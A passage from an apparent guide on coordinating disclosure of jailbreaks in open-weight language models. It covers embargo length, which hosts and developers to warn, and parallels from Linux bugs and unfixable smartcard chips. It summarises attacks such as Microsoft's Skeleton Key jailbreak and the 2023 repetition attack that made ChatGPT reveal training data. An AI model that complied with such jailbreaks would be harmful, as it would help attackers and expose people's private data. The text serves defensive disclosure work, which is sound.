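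It is less clear whether inference providers are among the recipients. Carnegie Mellon University lists model-hosting platforms as possible recipients, and Hugging Face helped to design the system. Longpre and colleagues classed none of the organisations they consulted as inference providers, although some of the developers among them, such as Google, also rent out other companies' models. When a report names a model, the system automatically adds the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and databases. A company that only hosts the model would receive the report only if the researcher added it or CERT/CC thought to notify it. The subscription centre proposed in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* would suit providers better, because a provider could sign up to receive alerts for the name of every model it hosts.

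Most of this is still a plan. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, they called the tool a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether people report more flaws with it or companies fix them faster. A researcher using it now should check which recipients have received her report and write to the others.

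### What the large developers tell each other

Some warnings spread between AI companies without the finder's help. In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks, details of attackers and details of dangerous capabilities as examples of what the agreement covers. Its progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026), announced that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks. Participation is voluntary, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

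The Frontier Model Forum has few members, and its current membership is uncertain. In testimony from June 2026, Chris Meserole, its executive director, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as "our six member firms" (Meserole, 2026). In August, the Forum's home page showed only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is unclear whether Amazon and Meta had left or the page was incomplete. Their membership matters here because Meta published the Llama weights and Amazon hosts many open-weight models for its customers.

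Neither list includes the companies behind DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral, or any company whose only business is hosting. A jailbreak that the researcher reports to Anthropic may therefore reach Google, which can protect the open-weight models it hosts, but it will not reach the Chinese developer that trained the model or a small provider that serves the same weights. The agreement gives the researcher no reason to leave anyone off her own list of companies to warn.

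### A clearinghouse, and what its embargo would wait for

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle the whole disclosure process. It would verify the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, work with outside specialists to grade each report on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would then give the developers "reasonable time to fix" the problem. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish with credit, pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish statistics on how long each model took to fix. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, where no single vendor can permanently suppress a finding.

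The proposal starts from the premise that once companies learn of a jailbreak, they "can usually implement a fix". That is reasonable for a closed model, if somewhat optimistic given the 2023 attack, whose discoverers could make new versions as fast as companies blocked the old ones. It is false for weights that people have already downloaded, so the embargo would never end, and a published time-to-fix would be either infinite or misleading because it covered only the newest release.

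The clearinghouse could still handle such a flaw by asking the providers that host the model to run the finder's test, then reporting how many pass. The proposal's list, which includes developers and governments, would have to add hosts and deployers. The embargo would end on a fixed date, or earlier if every provider on the list had passed. The clearinghouse would also have to proceed without developers who refuse to take part, as CERT/CC already does with software vendors who don't answer. A fund that depends on developers' contributions might have difficulty paying for flaws in the models of companies that contribute nothing.

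### Microsoft's Skeleton Key warning

Microsoft's 2024 warning about a jailbreak shows who can do what when one technique works on many models. On 26 June, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, announced the technique, which the company named Skeleton Key. Microsoft staff had tested it in April and May on seven models from six other companies: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R+. All seven complied with requests they should have refused, including requests about explosives and biological weapons.

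In its announcement, Microsoft said it had first shared the findings with other AI providers under the usual disclosure procedures, but it did not name them or say when it had contacted them. They were presumably the developers of the models it had tested. Given the test dates, they could have had at most about twelve weeks' notice before publication.

Their options during that time varied. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could change the models or the filters for every user. Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models, could act as a host. It set its input filter to detect the attack on the models it manages in Azure and updated its Copilot assistants. Meta had published the Llama 3 weights in April, so it could only advise people and train the next model differently. Cohere was in between because it ran Command R+ as a service but had also put the weights online for non-commercial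 use.

A company running Llama 3 on its own machines learned of the technique in June, when the public did. Microsoft publicly advised filtering inputs and outputs, strengthening the system message and watching for patterns of abuse. That advice was sensible, but a company that needed six weeks to install an output filter was exposed for that long after the technique became public. Microsoft could have shortened that exposure by warning other hosts of Llama 3 as well as its developer. Its announcement does not make clear whether it did so.

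Microsoft's own customers were the best protected on the day of disclosure. That was not improper, since a company that finds a flaw will naturally protect its own service first. But when the finder also hosts models, someone without a competing product should review the list of who gets advance warning.

### When the list is too long or too short

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. The 1% is a guess, and the recipients' mistakes won't be independent, but warning hundreds of deployers is effectively the same as telling the public.

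If only a few companies are warned, the others face the same danger on the day of publication without having prepared, while their larger competitors are ready. The embargo over Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most computers, had this problem and also leaked early. Google's researchers told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Before that date, programmers working on the Linux operating system had to make unusually large and hurried changes in public view. The Register, a technology news site, wrote about the changes on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

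Google, Amazon and Microsoft had been able to prepare their clouds, but many smaller cloud companies had not. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, one of the smaller companies, told the Wall Street Journal later that month that others had a six-month head start and that his company was scrambling. The newspaper also reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel had chosen whom to tell largely by how much they could help prepare and test the fixes. That rule is defensible, but to those left out it looked as if Intel had chosen its biggest customers.

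The researcher can watch for signs of either failure. Signs of a leak include strangers asking her about details she has told only to recipients, or her test phrase appearing in requests to a provider she has not yet warned. Software for running open-weight models is often developed in public, so a sudden unexplained change to its filters gives the same kind of hint as the Linux changes did. If she sees any of these signs, the companies still waiting should get everything immediately, and she should bring the date forward.

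A warning list that is too short is harder to notice than one that is too long, because the hosts left off it don't know about the warning and so can't complain. The person who keeps the list can ask a coordinator which hosts are missing and check whether every company on it was already easy to reach. Longpre and colleagues worry about a related bias in their own design, because a large firm can afford to connect its systems to machine-readable reports and a small one may not be able to.

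The researcher can tell a wide group of hosts that a certain kind of flaw exists, how serious it is and when she will publish. That is enough for them to put staff on call and check that their filters work. She can send the test and the examples to the smaller group that has agreed to keep them private. Some hosts in the wider group may guess the technique from her description, so she should limit the description to the harm.

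### Whether the law requires a warning

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to warn the companies hosting their models. It obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and developers who publish their model's weights are not exempt. But a serious incident must have led to harm, such as a death, damage to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that a researcher has only demonstrated on her own machine does not qualify. The reports also go to officials, and developers are not required to tell the companies hosting the model.

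Article 53 of the EU AI Act may help deployers more. It requires developers to give companies that build on their models up-to-date information about the models' capabilities and limitations. A known jailbreak is arguably a limitation, in which case developers should tell these companies about it, though the Act does not say how quickly. Developers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 73 will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, again to the authorities.

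The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, comes closer to a duty to warn. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. It is unsettled whether model weights published on their own count as a product under this law, and the law mostly excludes software that nobody supplies commercially. It more clearly covers an assistant that a company sells with the model built in.

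Even where the law applies, it covers only some flaws. It defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. Hidden text that hijacks a company's assistant fits this definition, so the manufacturer would have to report it and warn its users. The definition does not cover a fraudster who jailbreaks a copy of the model on his own computer, because he owns the system.

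## Choosing the length of the embargo

Every warning the researcher sends has to give a publication date. The usual embargo for software vulnerabilities is 45 to 90 days, which allows time for a patch. A released model can't be patched, so the date should depend on what the recipients can do before publication. For inference providers, that mostly means installing a filter, which takes days or weeks.

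### Short embargoes in Linux

Linux distributions already work with short embargoes. A distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, packages the Linux operating system with thousands of other programs. Its staff usually get the fix for a bug from whoever maintains the program, then test and ship it. Openwall, a security project, runs private mailing lists on which distributions hear of bugs shortly before the public does. Its *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, which sets out the rules, tells reporters to first ask themselves "what reasonable action" the distributions "may take within the embargo period". The maximum embargo is 14 days, but Openwall prefers fewer than 7 and considers one day a reasonable minimum. It admits only distributions with a record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a bug becoming public, because the users of a slower one would gain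 little from early notice.

The 14-day limit that came up in a debate among software maintainers in April 2026 already existed in 2012. Openwall (2012) extended it to as many as 19 days for bugs reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication would fall on a Monday or Tuesday. The current rule no longer has that extension.

In 2012, a member of the distros and linux-distros mailing lists complained that a week was too short to prepare and test updates. The lists' maintainer, Solar Designer (2012), defended short embargoes in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*. He argued that they get fixes to users sooner and leave less time for leaks and rediscovery. They also spare vendors who are ready early from holding back their updates until the others are ready.

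The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, count the embargo from when a fix is ready. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, they will hold back the fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and large rollouts. Openwall counts from when the report reaches the list, whether or not a fix exists. The researcher needs to count from the report, as Openwall does, because she has no fix.

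A provider that runs a filter on its own machines can switch it on as soon as it is ready and protect its customers during the embargo. Outsiders see only that certain requests fail, whereas anyone can examine a patch and work out what it repairs. Openwall therefore has good reason to bar distributions from shipping even an undocumented fix before the agreed date.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. All of its inputs are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

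| Input | Symbol | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Daily harm from attackers who already know the flaw | a | 1 |
| Daily harm that new attackers add after publication | b | 10 |
| Share of all harm that users avoid once they know of the flaw | g | 0.2 |
| Day on which the filters arrive | t | 10 |
| Share of harm that the filters remove | f | 0.3 |
| Daily benefit of publication to researchers, buyers and other developers | L | varies |

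The value of f assumes that 60% of the model's use goes through hosts and that their filters stop half of the attacks there (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

If the researcher publishes nothing, the daily harm before the filters arrive is a = 1. If she publishes, there are more attackers, but informed users avoid a fifth of the harm, so the daily harm is (a + b)(1 − g) = 11 × 0.8 = 8.8. Publication therefore adds 7.8 units of harm a day. From day 10, the filters cut both totals by 30%, to 0.7 and 6.16, so publication adds 5.46 units a day.

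She should publish on the first day when the benefit, L, exceeds the added harm:

- If L is above 7.8, she should publish at once.
- If L is between 5.46 and 7.8, she should wait ten days for the filters and then publish.
- If L is below 5.46, she should warn the recipients privately and not publish.

Suppose L is 6.5. Publishing immediately would do a net 1.3 units of damage a day until the filters arrived ten days later, or 13 in all, so waiting ten days is right. After that, each day of secrecy loses 1.04 units of benefit. A 90-day embargo would avoid the 13 units of damage but lose about 83 units of benefit over the remaining 80 days, so she would have done better to publish on the first day.

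The two thresholds don't depend on when the filters arrive. If providers needed 40 days instead of ten, she would wait 40 days in the middle case, and her choice in the other two cases wouldn't change. But if no provider installs a filter, both thresholds are 7.8 and the middle case disappears. She should then publish immediately or not at all, because an embargo would be pointless.

Better filters widen the middle case, in which it is right to wait for filters before publishing. If filters removed 80% of the harm, publication would add 1.56 units a day after they arrived, and waiting for them would be right for any L between 1.56 and 7.8. Filters could remove that much only for a model with more hosted use than the one in the table, because 60% of that model's harm passes through hosts and filters cannot affect the rest.

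The answer also changes when publication attracts no new attackers. With b at zero, publishing reduces daily harm from 1 to 0.8, so she should publish at once even if nobody else benefits. The same is true as long as new attackers would add less than a quarter of the harm that existing ones do. At exactly a quarter, daily harm after publication would be 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the same as without it.

Providers will finish at different times, and she need not wait for all of them. With L at 6.5, publication becomes worthwhile once the filters in place remove about 17% of the harm. One large provider might achieve that on day 4, and a small one that wants another month should not delay publication.

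### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the filters remove the same share of harm every day. But an attacker blocked by a provider can download the weights and continue, so f is smaller than the hosted share suggests. The example also ignores that publication will probably prompt some providers she never warned to install filters.

The example assumes that new attackers do the same harm every day. In practice, interest in a jailbreak probably peaks in the weeks after publication and then fades as people move to other models. If so, the example overstates the harm from publishing, and a finder who has decided to stay silent should reconsider every few months. Average daily harm is also a poor guide for a flaw with a small chance of helping someone kill thousands of people, because an average hides the worst cases.

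The example's most important omission is rediscovery. It holds a at 1 indefinitely, as if nobody else will ever find the flaw. If some of the people who would have learned of it from her publication find it themselves, total potential harm stays at 11, but part of it moves from b to a. Publication then adds 8.8 − a per day before the filters and 0.7 × (8.8 − a) per day after them. If L is 3, she should never publish in the original example. But with rediscovery, she should publish once a has passed about 4.5, because roughly a third of the potential new attackers already have the flaw. If a grew by 0.1 per day, this would happen after 35 days.

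She cannot observe a directly, so she needs some idea of how fast other people find the same things.

### How often maintainers see the same bug twice

The best recent evidence comes from software. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, started a thread on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. His projects were receiving many reports of bugs found with AI tools. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same bugs, and to stop handling them in secret.

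People who handle reports for other projects have also seen duplicates. Lang (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that several independent groups, all using AI, were reporting the same issue to his cryptography team at Red Hat before the embargo had ended. In the same thread, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, said he saw duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026). Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

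Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer quoted by Willison (2026), said that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said that duplicate reports, which had never occurred before, now came daily.

In the thread, Tarreau (2026) wrote that embargoes "now play against security" because they leave users exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. Months earlier, he had predicted that embargoes would end. He leaves unneeded details out of the public description of a fix, then merges and releases the fix immediately.

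The Linux kernel's documentation now tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public, since several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It still asks them to keep the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, out of public view and offer it to maintainers privately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, Torvalds, who leads the project, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed people running the same tools on the same code.

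In a message that Bachmeyer (2026) reproduces, Alan Coopersmith cited the kernel's rule and a presentation about three widely used DNS servers, the programs that translate web addresses, as signs that other maintainers agreed with Stanley. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* reports that Tarreau wrote the kernel's new documentation, so his messages and the kernel's rule count as one source, while Samba and Red Hat are separate sources.

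Duplicate reports probably understate how many people know of a bug, because criminals who find it do not report it. The reports also come from a period when many people had just started running the same tools on the same old code. If the easy bugs run out, duplicates may become rarer. Bagnall's figure also does not show how much time passed between the reports, which anyone setting an embargo would want to know.

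### The case for keeping embargoes

Dahlman (2026) objected to treating all AI-found bugs alike, arguing that a bug someone found by running a small model on a home computer is different from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Tarreau answered that a determined person could run a small model many times, and that the larger model only finds the same bugs sooner.

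Dahlman and Tarreau disagree about how well the effort behind a discovery predicts its rediscovery. Dahlman's argument seems stronger for the first few weeks, since a tenfold difference in effort ought to matter over such a short time. Tarreau's is stronger over 90 days. The researcher can use her own effort as a rough guide. If she found the jailbreak in an afternoon with a published method, she should assume that others have it. If it took months and a method of her own, she has more reason to give providers the full time they ask for.

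Dahlman also denied that dropping embargoes speeds up repairs. AI has made it easier to find bugs but has helped less with fixing them, and a sudden publication forces maintainers to drop other work. Similarly, if a researcher publishes without notice, an inference provider's engineers have to write a filter in a hurry and are more likely to block innocent customers.

One of Stanley's original worries was that a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help fix a secret bug might reveal it to later users, because chatbot companies train on what people type. Dahlman replied that training a new model takes far longer than the lists' 14-day maximum embargo. Stanley (2026) later cited an estimate that new data takes about six months to reach public chatbots, twice the 90-day maximum his projects allow, though he did not trust the figure to hold for every service. A provider that drafts its filter with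 a chatbot runs the same small risk, which the researcher can reduce by asking recipients to use a model on their own machines.

Stanley was more concerned about the harm done by secrecy. Handling so many reports in private had led to accidents that broke embargoes early, and a public report lets more people help with the fix. A poster writing from an AI vendor's sales address called this absurd, arguing that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer answered that private handling can also delay the patch, and that nobody knows who else has run the same tool and kept quiet about the result. Stanley decided to keep reminding his colleagues to avoid embargoes "unless necessary".

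### Copy Fail

A Linux flaw from the same spring shows that a long embargo can still achieve little. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw partly with an AI tool and reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. The flaw lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine take complete control of it. The kernel developers committed a patch on 1 April, and Theori published the flaw on 29 April, 37 days after the report.

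In that time nobody warned the distributions, whose updates most users rely on. Red Hat's *Beyond automation* says that Red Hat and other distributions learned of the attack on the same day as the public. Red Hat issued its first security advisory five days later, on 4 May, and had 1,132 support cases about the flaw by noon on 12 May.

The kernel team had known how serious it was. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, quotes one of the finders as saying that they included a working exploit in their report and later learned that such details do not automatically reach the distributions. James also found that a message on a public kernel list had described the nature of the problem as early as 27 March. Anyone watching that list closely could have learned of the problem a month before Red Hat did.

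A finder who reports a flaw in public weights only to the developer could cause the same failure. The developer might spend five weeks confirming the result and preparing a better successor while the companies hosting the old model did not know about the flaw. In the worked example, the embargo would then end with no filters in place.

A related flaw, Dirty Frag, became public early for another reason. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with the maintainers to publish on 12 May, but an exploit for part of it appeared on 7 May. The exploit's developer, SiCk (2026), wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he had read the fix after the maintainers put it in the public code, recognised what it repaired and built an attack from it. He told iTnews that he used no AI for this, and he had not known about the embargo. The iTnews headline, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*,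 suggests instead that two people had found the same bug independently.

This is a reason not to publish a fix quietly during an embargo. It does not show how often people rediscover bugs, so it should be counted separately from the duplicates at Samba and Red Hat. Bagnall thinks AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, and concludes that vendors should release their patches at the same time. For an open-weight model, corrected weights or a public change to hosting software would give attackers a similar clue. A developer that wants to release either should wait until the publication date, when the providers already have their filters running.

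### From software bugs to model flaws

All these duplicates are bugs in program code. We have to infer whether people rediscover flaws in AI models as often, and there are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower rate.

Public weights are at least as easy to search for flaws as public code. Anyone can run an automated attack continuously on a private copy without a provider noticing. Many people use the same published methods, and some hunt for jailbreaks as a hobby. On this reasoning, a jailbreak is unlikely to stay secret for long.

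But many different inputs can have much the same effect as a given jailbreak. People who attack the same model may find different jailbreaks, whereas those attacking a program often find the same faulty line. Keeping her jailbreak secret for a year could then protect people very little, because attackers would have others. In the example, b would be small from the start, which favours early publication. It is close to zero for people running their own copies, since they can remove the model's refusals anyway.

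The one documented rediscovery of a flaw in a language model concerns the attack on ChatGPT that Google gave OpenAI 90 days to address. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a certain kind of repetitive request made ChatGPT stop responding in its usual style and reproduce text from its training data, sometimes including personal details. The researchers recovered over ten thousand passages with about $200 of queries.

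A member of Nasr's team noticed odd behaviour in ChatGPT on 11 July 2023. The team confirmed only on 31 July that the text ChatGPT was producing came from its training data, according to their account in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. By early August, several independent researchers had found the behaviour too, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter, but none of them realised where the text came from. Nasr's team wrote to OpenAI on 30 August. By then the request that triggered the behaviour had been public for weeks, but the source of the text was not publicly known.

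Other people rediscovered the trigger within a month, but nobody is known to have published the full finding in the four months before the paper appeared. Keeping such a finding secret is more useful than the duplicates at Samba would suggest, because attackers have to understand what they have found before they can use it. However, this is one case, and it concerns a closed model with an enormous number of users.

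### What each developer got in 2023

Nasr and colleagues also studied models whose weights anyone could download. They published on 28 November, 90 days after writing to OpenAI, which could change every copy of its model. They sent early drafts to the creators of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA, who could not change copies already downloaded, but they describe no waiting period for these developers.

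The researchers may have treated the open models differently from ChatGPT because there was little left to keep secret about the attacks on them. Those attacks used a method that some of the same researchers had published in 2021, and between about 0.2% and 1.4% of the text that nine of these models produced was copied from their training data. The ChatGPT attack was new and, as far as the researchers knew, worked on no other commercial model they had tested. The difference in treatment fits the worked example, since publishing a known technique adds few new attackers. But it is poor evidence of what the researchers would have done with a new attack on public weights, and they do not say that an embargo would be pointless for such models.

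The 90 days did not produce a complete fix for ChatGPT either. After publication, 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that ChatGPT refused when its reporter tried the attack. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that the behaviour could still be triggered in a version of the same model that Microsoft hosted in its Azure cloud. A closed model can have more than one host, and every host needs the warning.

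Nasr and colleagues distinguish an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. OpenAI could easily block one kind of request, but the model had still memorised training data that another request might extract. Filters on an open-weight model have the same limit. An embargo set to allow time for installing a filter therefore only allows time to block the attacks that the researcher describes.

### The days between launch and release

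Some open-weight models are closed for a short time before their weights are published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began selling access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro model through its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to the newspaper Metro Libre. During those 12 days, Moonshot could change every copy of the model.

Suppose the researcher had found her jailbreak in K3.1 Pro on 25 October. An ordinary embargo would have made sense, because a fix before the release on 4 November would have reached everyone. Moonshot could have trained the model further to resist the jailbreak, or postponed the release if ten days were too few. The release date would have determined the length of the embargo. Moonshot had announced that date in advance, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported on 24 October. A customary 90-day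 embargo would have run until 23 January 2027, 80 days after the last chance for a complete fix. The 14 days that Openwall allows would have ended four days after the release.

Her report would have had to be short and quick to check, and she would have had to say in the first line that the weights were due out within days. She might also have asked Moonshot to hold the weights back until its engineers had tested the fix. A company will not want to miss a release date it has promised customers, but a week's delay does it much less harm than a flaw it can never remove from other people's copies.

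Testing the hosted service would not have found every flaw. Moonshot could have been running filters around the model, and any flaw they hid would have appeared only when people ran the weights without them. The reasoning for released models applies to such a flaw, and two features of K3.1 Pro help. It has about 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, so most of its use probably goes through hosts. That makes it closer to the version of the example in which good filters remove most of the harm and waiting for them is usually right. Moonshot's licence also requires any company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot should therefore know who its largest hosts are, and the researcher could ask it to pass on her warning and find out how many days they need.

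If Moonshot had not answered her by the end of October, she would have had to decide within days whether to go public before the release. Publishing then would have alerted new attackers to the jailbreak, but the company could still have blocked it for every user and withheld the faulty weights, which was no longer possible from 4 November.

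## What followed when flaws in unfixable chips were disclosed

Nobody yet has long experience of what happens after someone publishes a flaw in public weights, but chip makers have faced a similar problem for years. Many chips keep their instructions or security method in circuits that nobody can change after manufacture, so a flaw stays in every copy until its owner replaces the chip. Companies could reduce the risk from Spectre and Meltdown with software updates, but in the four cases below they could do much less for devices people already owned. The finders in these cases differed widely in how much they kept secret.

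### MIFARE Classic: seven months' notice

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card chip that NXP, formerly Philips Semiconductors, developed in the mid-1990s. By 2008 people around the world were using about a billion of them as bus and train tickets and as door passes. The card and the reader check that they share a secret key, using a method that NXP kept confidential. A flaw let attackers work out the key with cheap equipment and then copy the card or change its data.

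In December 2007 two researchers, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, announced that they had reconstructed NXP's method, but they withheld part of it. A group at Radboud University Nijmegen then found an easy way to get the keys. The university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) gives the dates. The group told the Dutch government on Friday 7 March 2008, the day of the discovery, because national security might be at stake. Intelligence experts came on Saturday and confirmed that the attack worked. NXP was told on Sunday, and Trans Link Systems, the company behind the Dutch transport card, on Monday. On Wednesday the interior minister told parliament and the university told the press, without the details an attacker would need.

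The university knew of no technical remedy. It suggested keeping cards in metal holders when not in use and strengthening other checks at the door. The minister wrote that there were about two million such door passes in the Netherlands, according to the translation of her letter in Blackbag's *Mifare now fully broken*. She promised extra security across the government and said she was looking into bringing forward a new government pass using a different technology. UVA SRG's *NXP Statements* (2008) records that NXP had sent notices for users and card system installers by 17 March. The Wednesday announcement mattered because thousands of organisations used the cards, and the researchers could not have written to them all.

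In June the group sent NXP the paper it planned to present in October. NXP objected. The university offered to let an arbitrator settle the publication date, but NXP declined, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. NXP then asked a court in Arnhem to stop the paper.

The court refused the ban on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* sets out the reasoning. A ban would restrict the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and only a pressing social need, convincingly demonstrated, could justify that. NXP had not convinced the judge that publication would create security risks in the short term, as Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reported. Publication would also inform the public and help people take measures against the flaw. The judge held that NXP's losses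 came from making and selling a defective chip, which was NXP's own responsibility. He also found that the university had acted with due care, and its four months of restraint must have helped with that. This was a preliminary ruling about one chip, so someone who finds a flaw in a model could cite it but could not count on the same result.

The paper came out in October, seven months after the discovery. By then the group could recover a key in under a second from a small amount of data. The group also released a manuscript on how to detect cloned cards, according to a copy of the university's web page forwarded by n3td3v (2008) in *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*.

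### What the card operators did with the notice

Trans Link used the time mostly to watch for fraud. The Dutch card stores the traveller's balance on the chip, but the gates and readers also send a record of each journey to a central computer. In 2008 Trans Link improved that computer's checks. When the checks flagged a card, Trans Link added it to a blocklist, and the next reader the card touched would disable it.

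Replacing the chip took years, though a 2008 study had estimated that the card would last two years at most. Royal Holloway's *Migration Plan Review for the Dutch OV-Chipkaart* (2010) describes a plan to replace cards slowly and speed up only if a major fraud appeared. Meanwhile, the national roll-out went ahead with the flawed chip. A member of parliament complained that nearly ten million insecure cards were in circulation by early 2011, in a debate recorded in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications.

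Fraud with the OV-chipkaart was small and came late. Nelemans (2011), in *Rapportage Fraude met de OV-chipkaart*, a report that Trans Link's director sent to the transport minister, counted only a few suspicious cases in 2010, most of which turned out to be equipment faults. Prosecutors won a conviction against a man from Leiden who had altered cards with tools he found online, but fraud did not rise after newspapers covered his case. On 25 January 2011, journalists revealed that they had been travelling on cards doctored with a Windows program and a card reader that cost about €30. Within weeks Trans Link was detecting about 50 altered cards a day. That is about 350 a week, or roughly one in 5,000 of the 1.8 million cards in weekly use.

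The program exploited weaknesses that researchers had exposed in 2007 and 2008. Nelemans blamed the rise on publicity and on a tool that took no skill to use. That is plausible, since no such rise followed the Leiden case, but the program's author may have relied on the published research. Several groups had published by then, so nobody can say how much of the fraud resulted from the Radboud paper.

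Trans Link also had reasons to make its defences sound good. Jeroen van der Ham reported that when the computer magazine PC Active tested altered cards, only two were blocked, both on the national railway. Those two still worked on buses, trams and the metro, and the testers could remove the block with the same software.

A traveller could bypass the central computer by writing a false check-in onto his card at home, which a train conductor's device would accept without reporting anything. Trans Link estimated its total losses from fraud at €200,000 to €400,000 a month, but allowed for about €750,000 until it had changed the conductors' devices. Both figures are projections based on guesses about how many travellers would cheat.

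Chacksfield, in *Oyster card cloned*, reported that London's transport authority said it would stop any cloned card within 24 hours of discovering it, so a cheat could gain at most a day's travel. ITSO, the body that oversees smartcards on British public transport, ordered operators to stop issuing the chip after 2009 and withdraw it by the end of 2016, according to Electronic Payments International. Operators therefore had eight years after the paper to finish replacing a chip that was publicly known to be broken.

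A daily limit on losses works for bus fares but does little for a building, where an intruder may need to get in only once. Building owners who used the chips in door passes therefore had the most to gain from the early announcement, since they could post a guard or add a second check the same week.

### Megamos Crypto: two years of delay by court order

Volkswagen and several other car makers used the Megamos Crypto chip in their keys. The chip uses a secret algorithm to communicate with the car's immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Three researchers, including Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, found weaknesses that could let a thief imitate the key.

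The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish, and expected it to warn its customers. Volkswagen went to the High Court in London to stop them publishing the paper uncut. On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, in a judgment that The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) calls unusually short. He acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. He was also troubled that the researchers had extracted the algorithm from a program, available online, whose origins he thought murky.

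The Dutch court had seen no convincing evidence of a short-term danger, and the Radboud group had worked out NXP's method from how the cards behaved. Those differences partly explain the opposite results. The English order was also provisional, and legal commentators quoted by barnoldlaw (2013) warned that evidence at a full trial could change the outcome. The two sides eventually negotiated, and the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

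Those two years probably did little to protect cars already sold. Fixing such a car means changing parts in the car and its keys, and there is no sign that Volkswagen did this on any scale. Normal scrapping would have removed only about a seventh of the affected cars in that time, assuming that cars last 14 years and that the maker stopped using the chip on the day of the judgment. If the maker kept using it, the number of cars at risk may even have grown.

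The delay may have kept the method from some thieves, but the researchers argued that a determined thief could already have studied the program, which had been online since 2009. The lawsuit was so widely reported that motoring lawyers were writing about it by August 2013, as in motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013). Anyone who read about it knew which chip to look at, while owners had no independent account of how much risk they faced or whether a steering lock was worth buying. The people choosing chips for new models could have used the time.

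### BadUSB: one team waits and another publishes

Every USB stick contains a small controller that identifies the device to the computer. In 2014 Karsten Nohl, who had worked on the MIFARE chip, and a colleague at SR Labs showed that an attacker could reprogram that controller to make the stick act as a keyboard and type commands. Reinstalling the computer's operating system would not remove the attacker's code from the stick.

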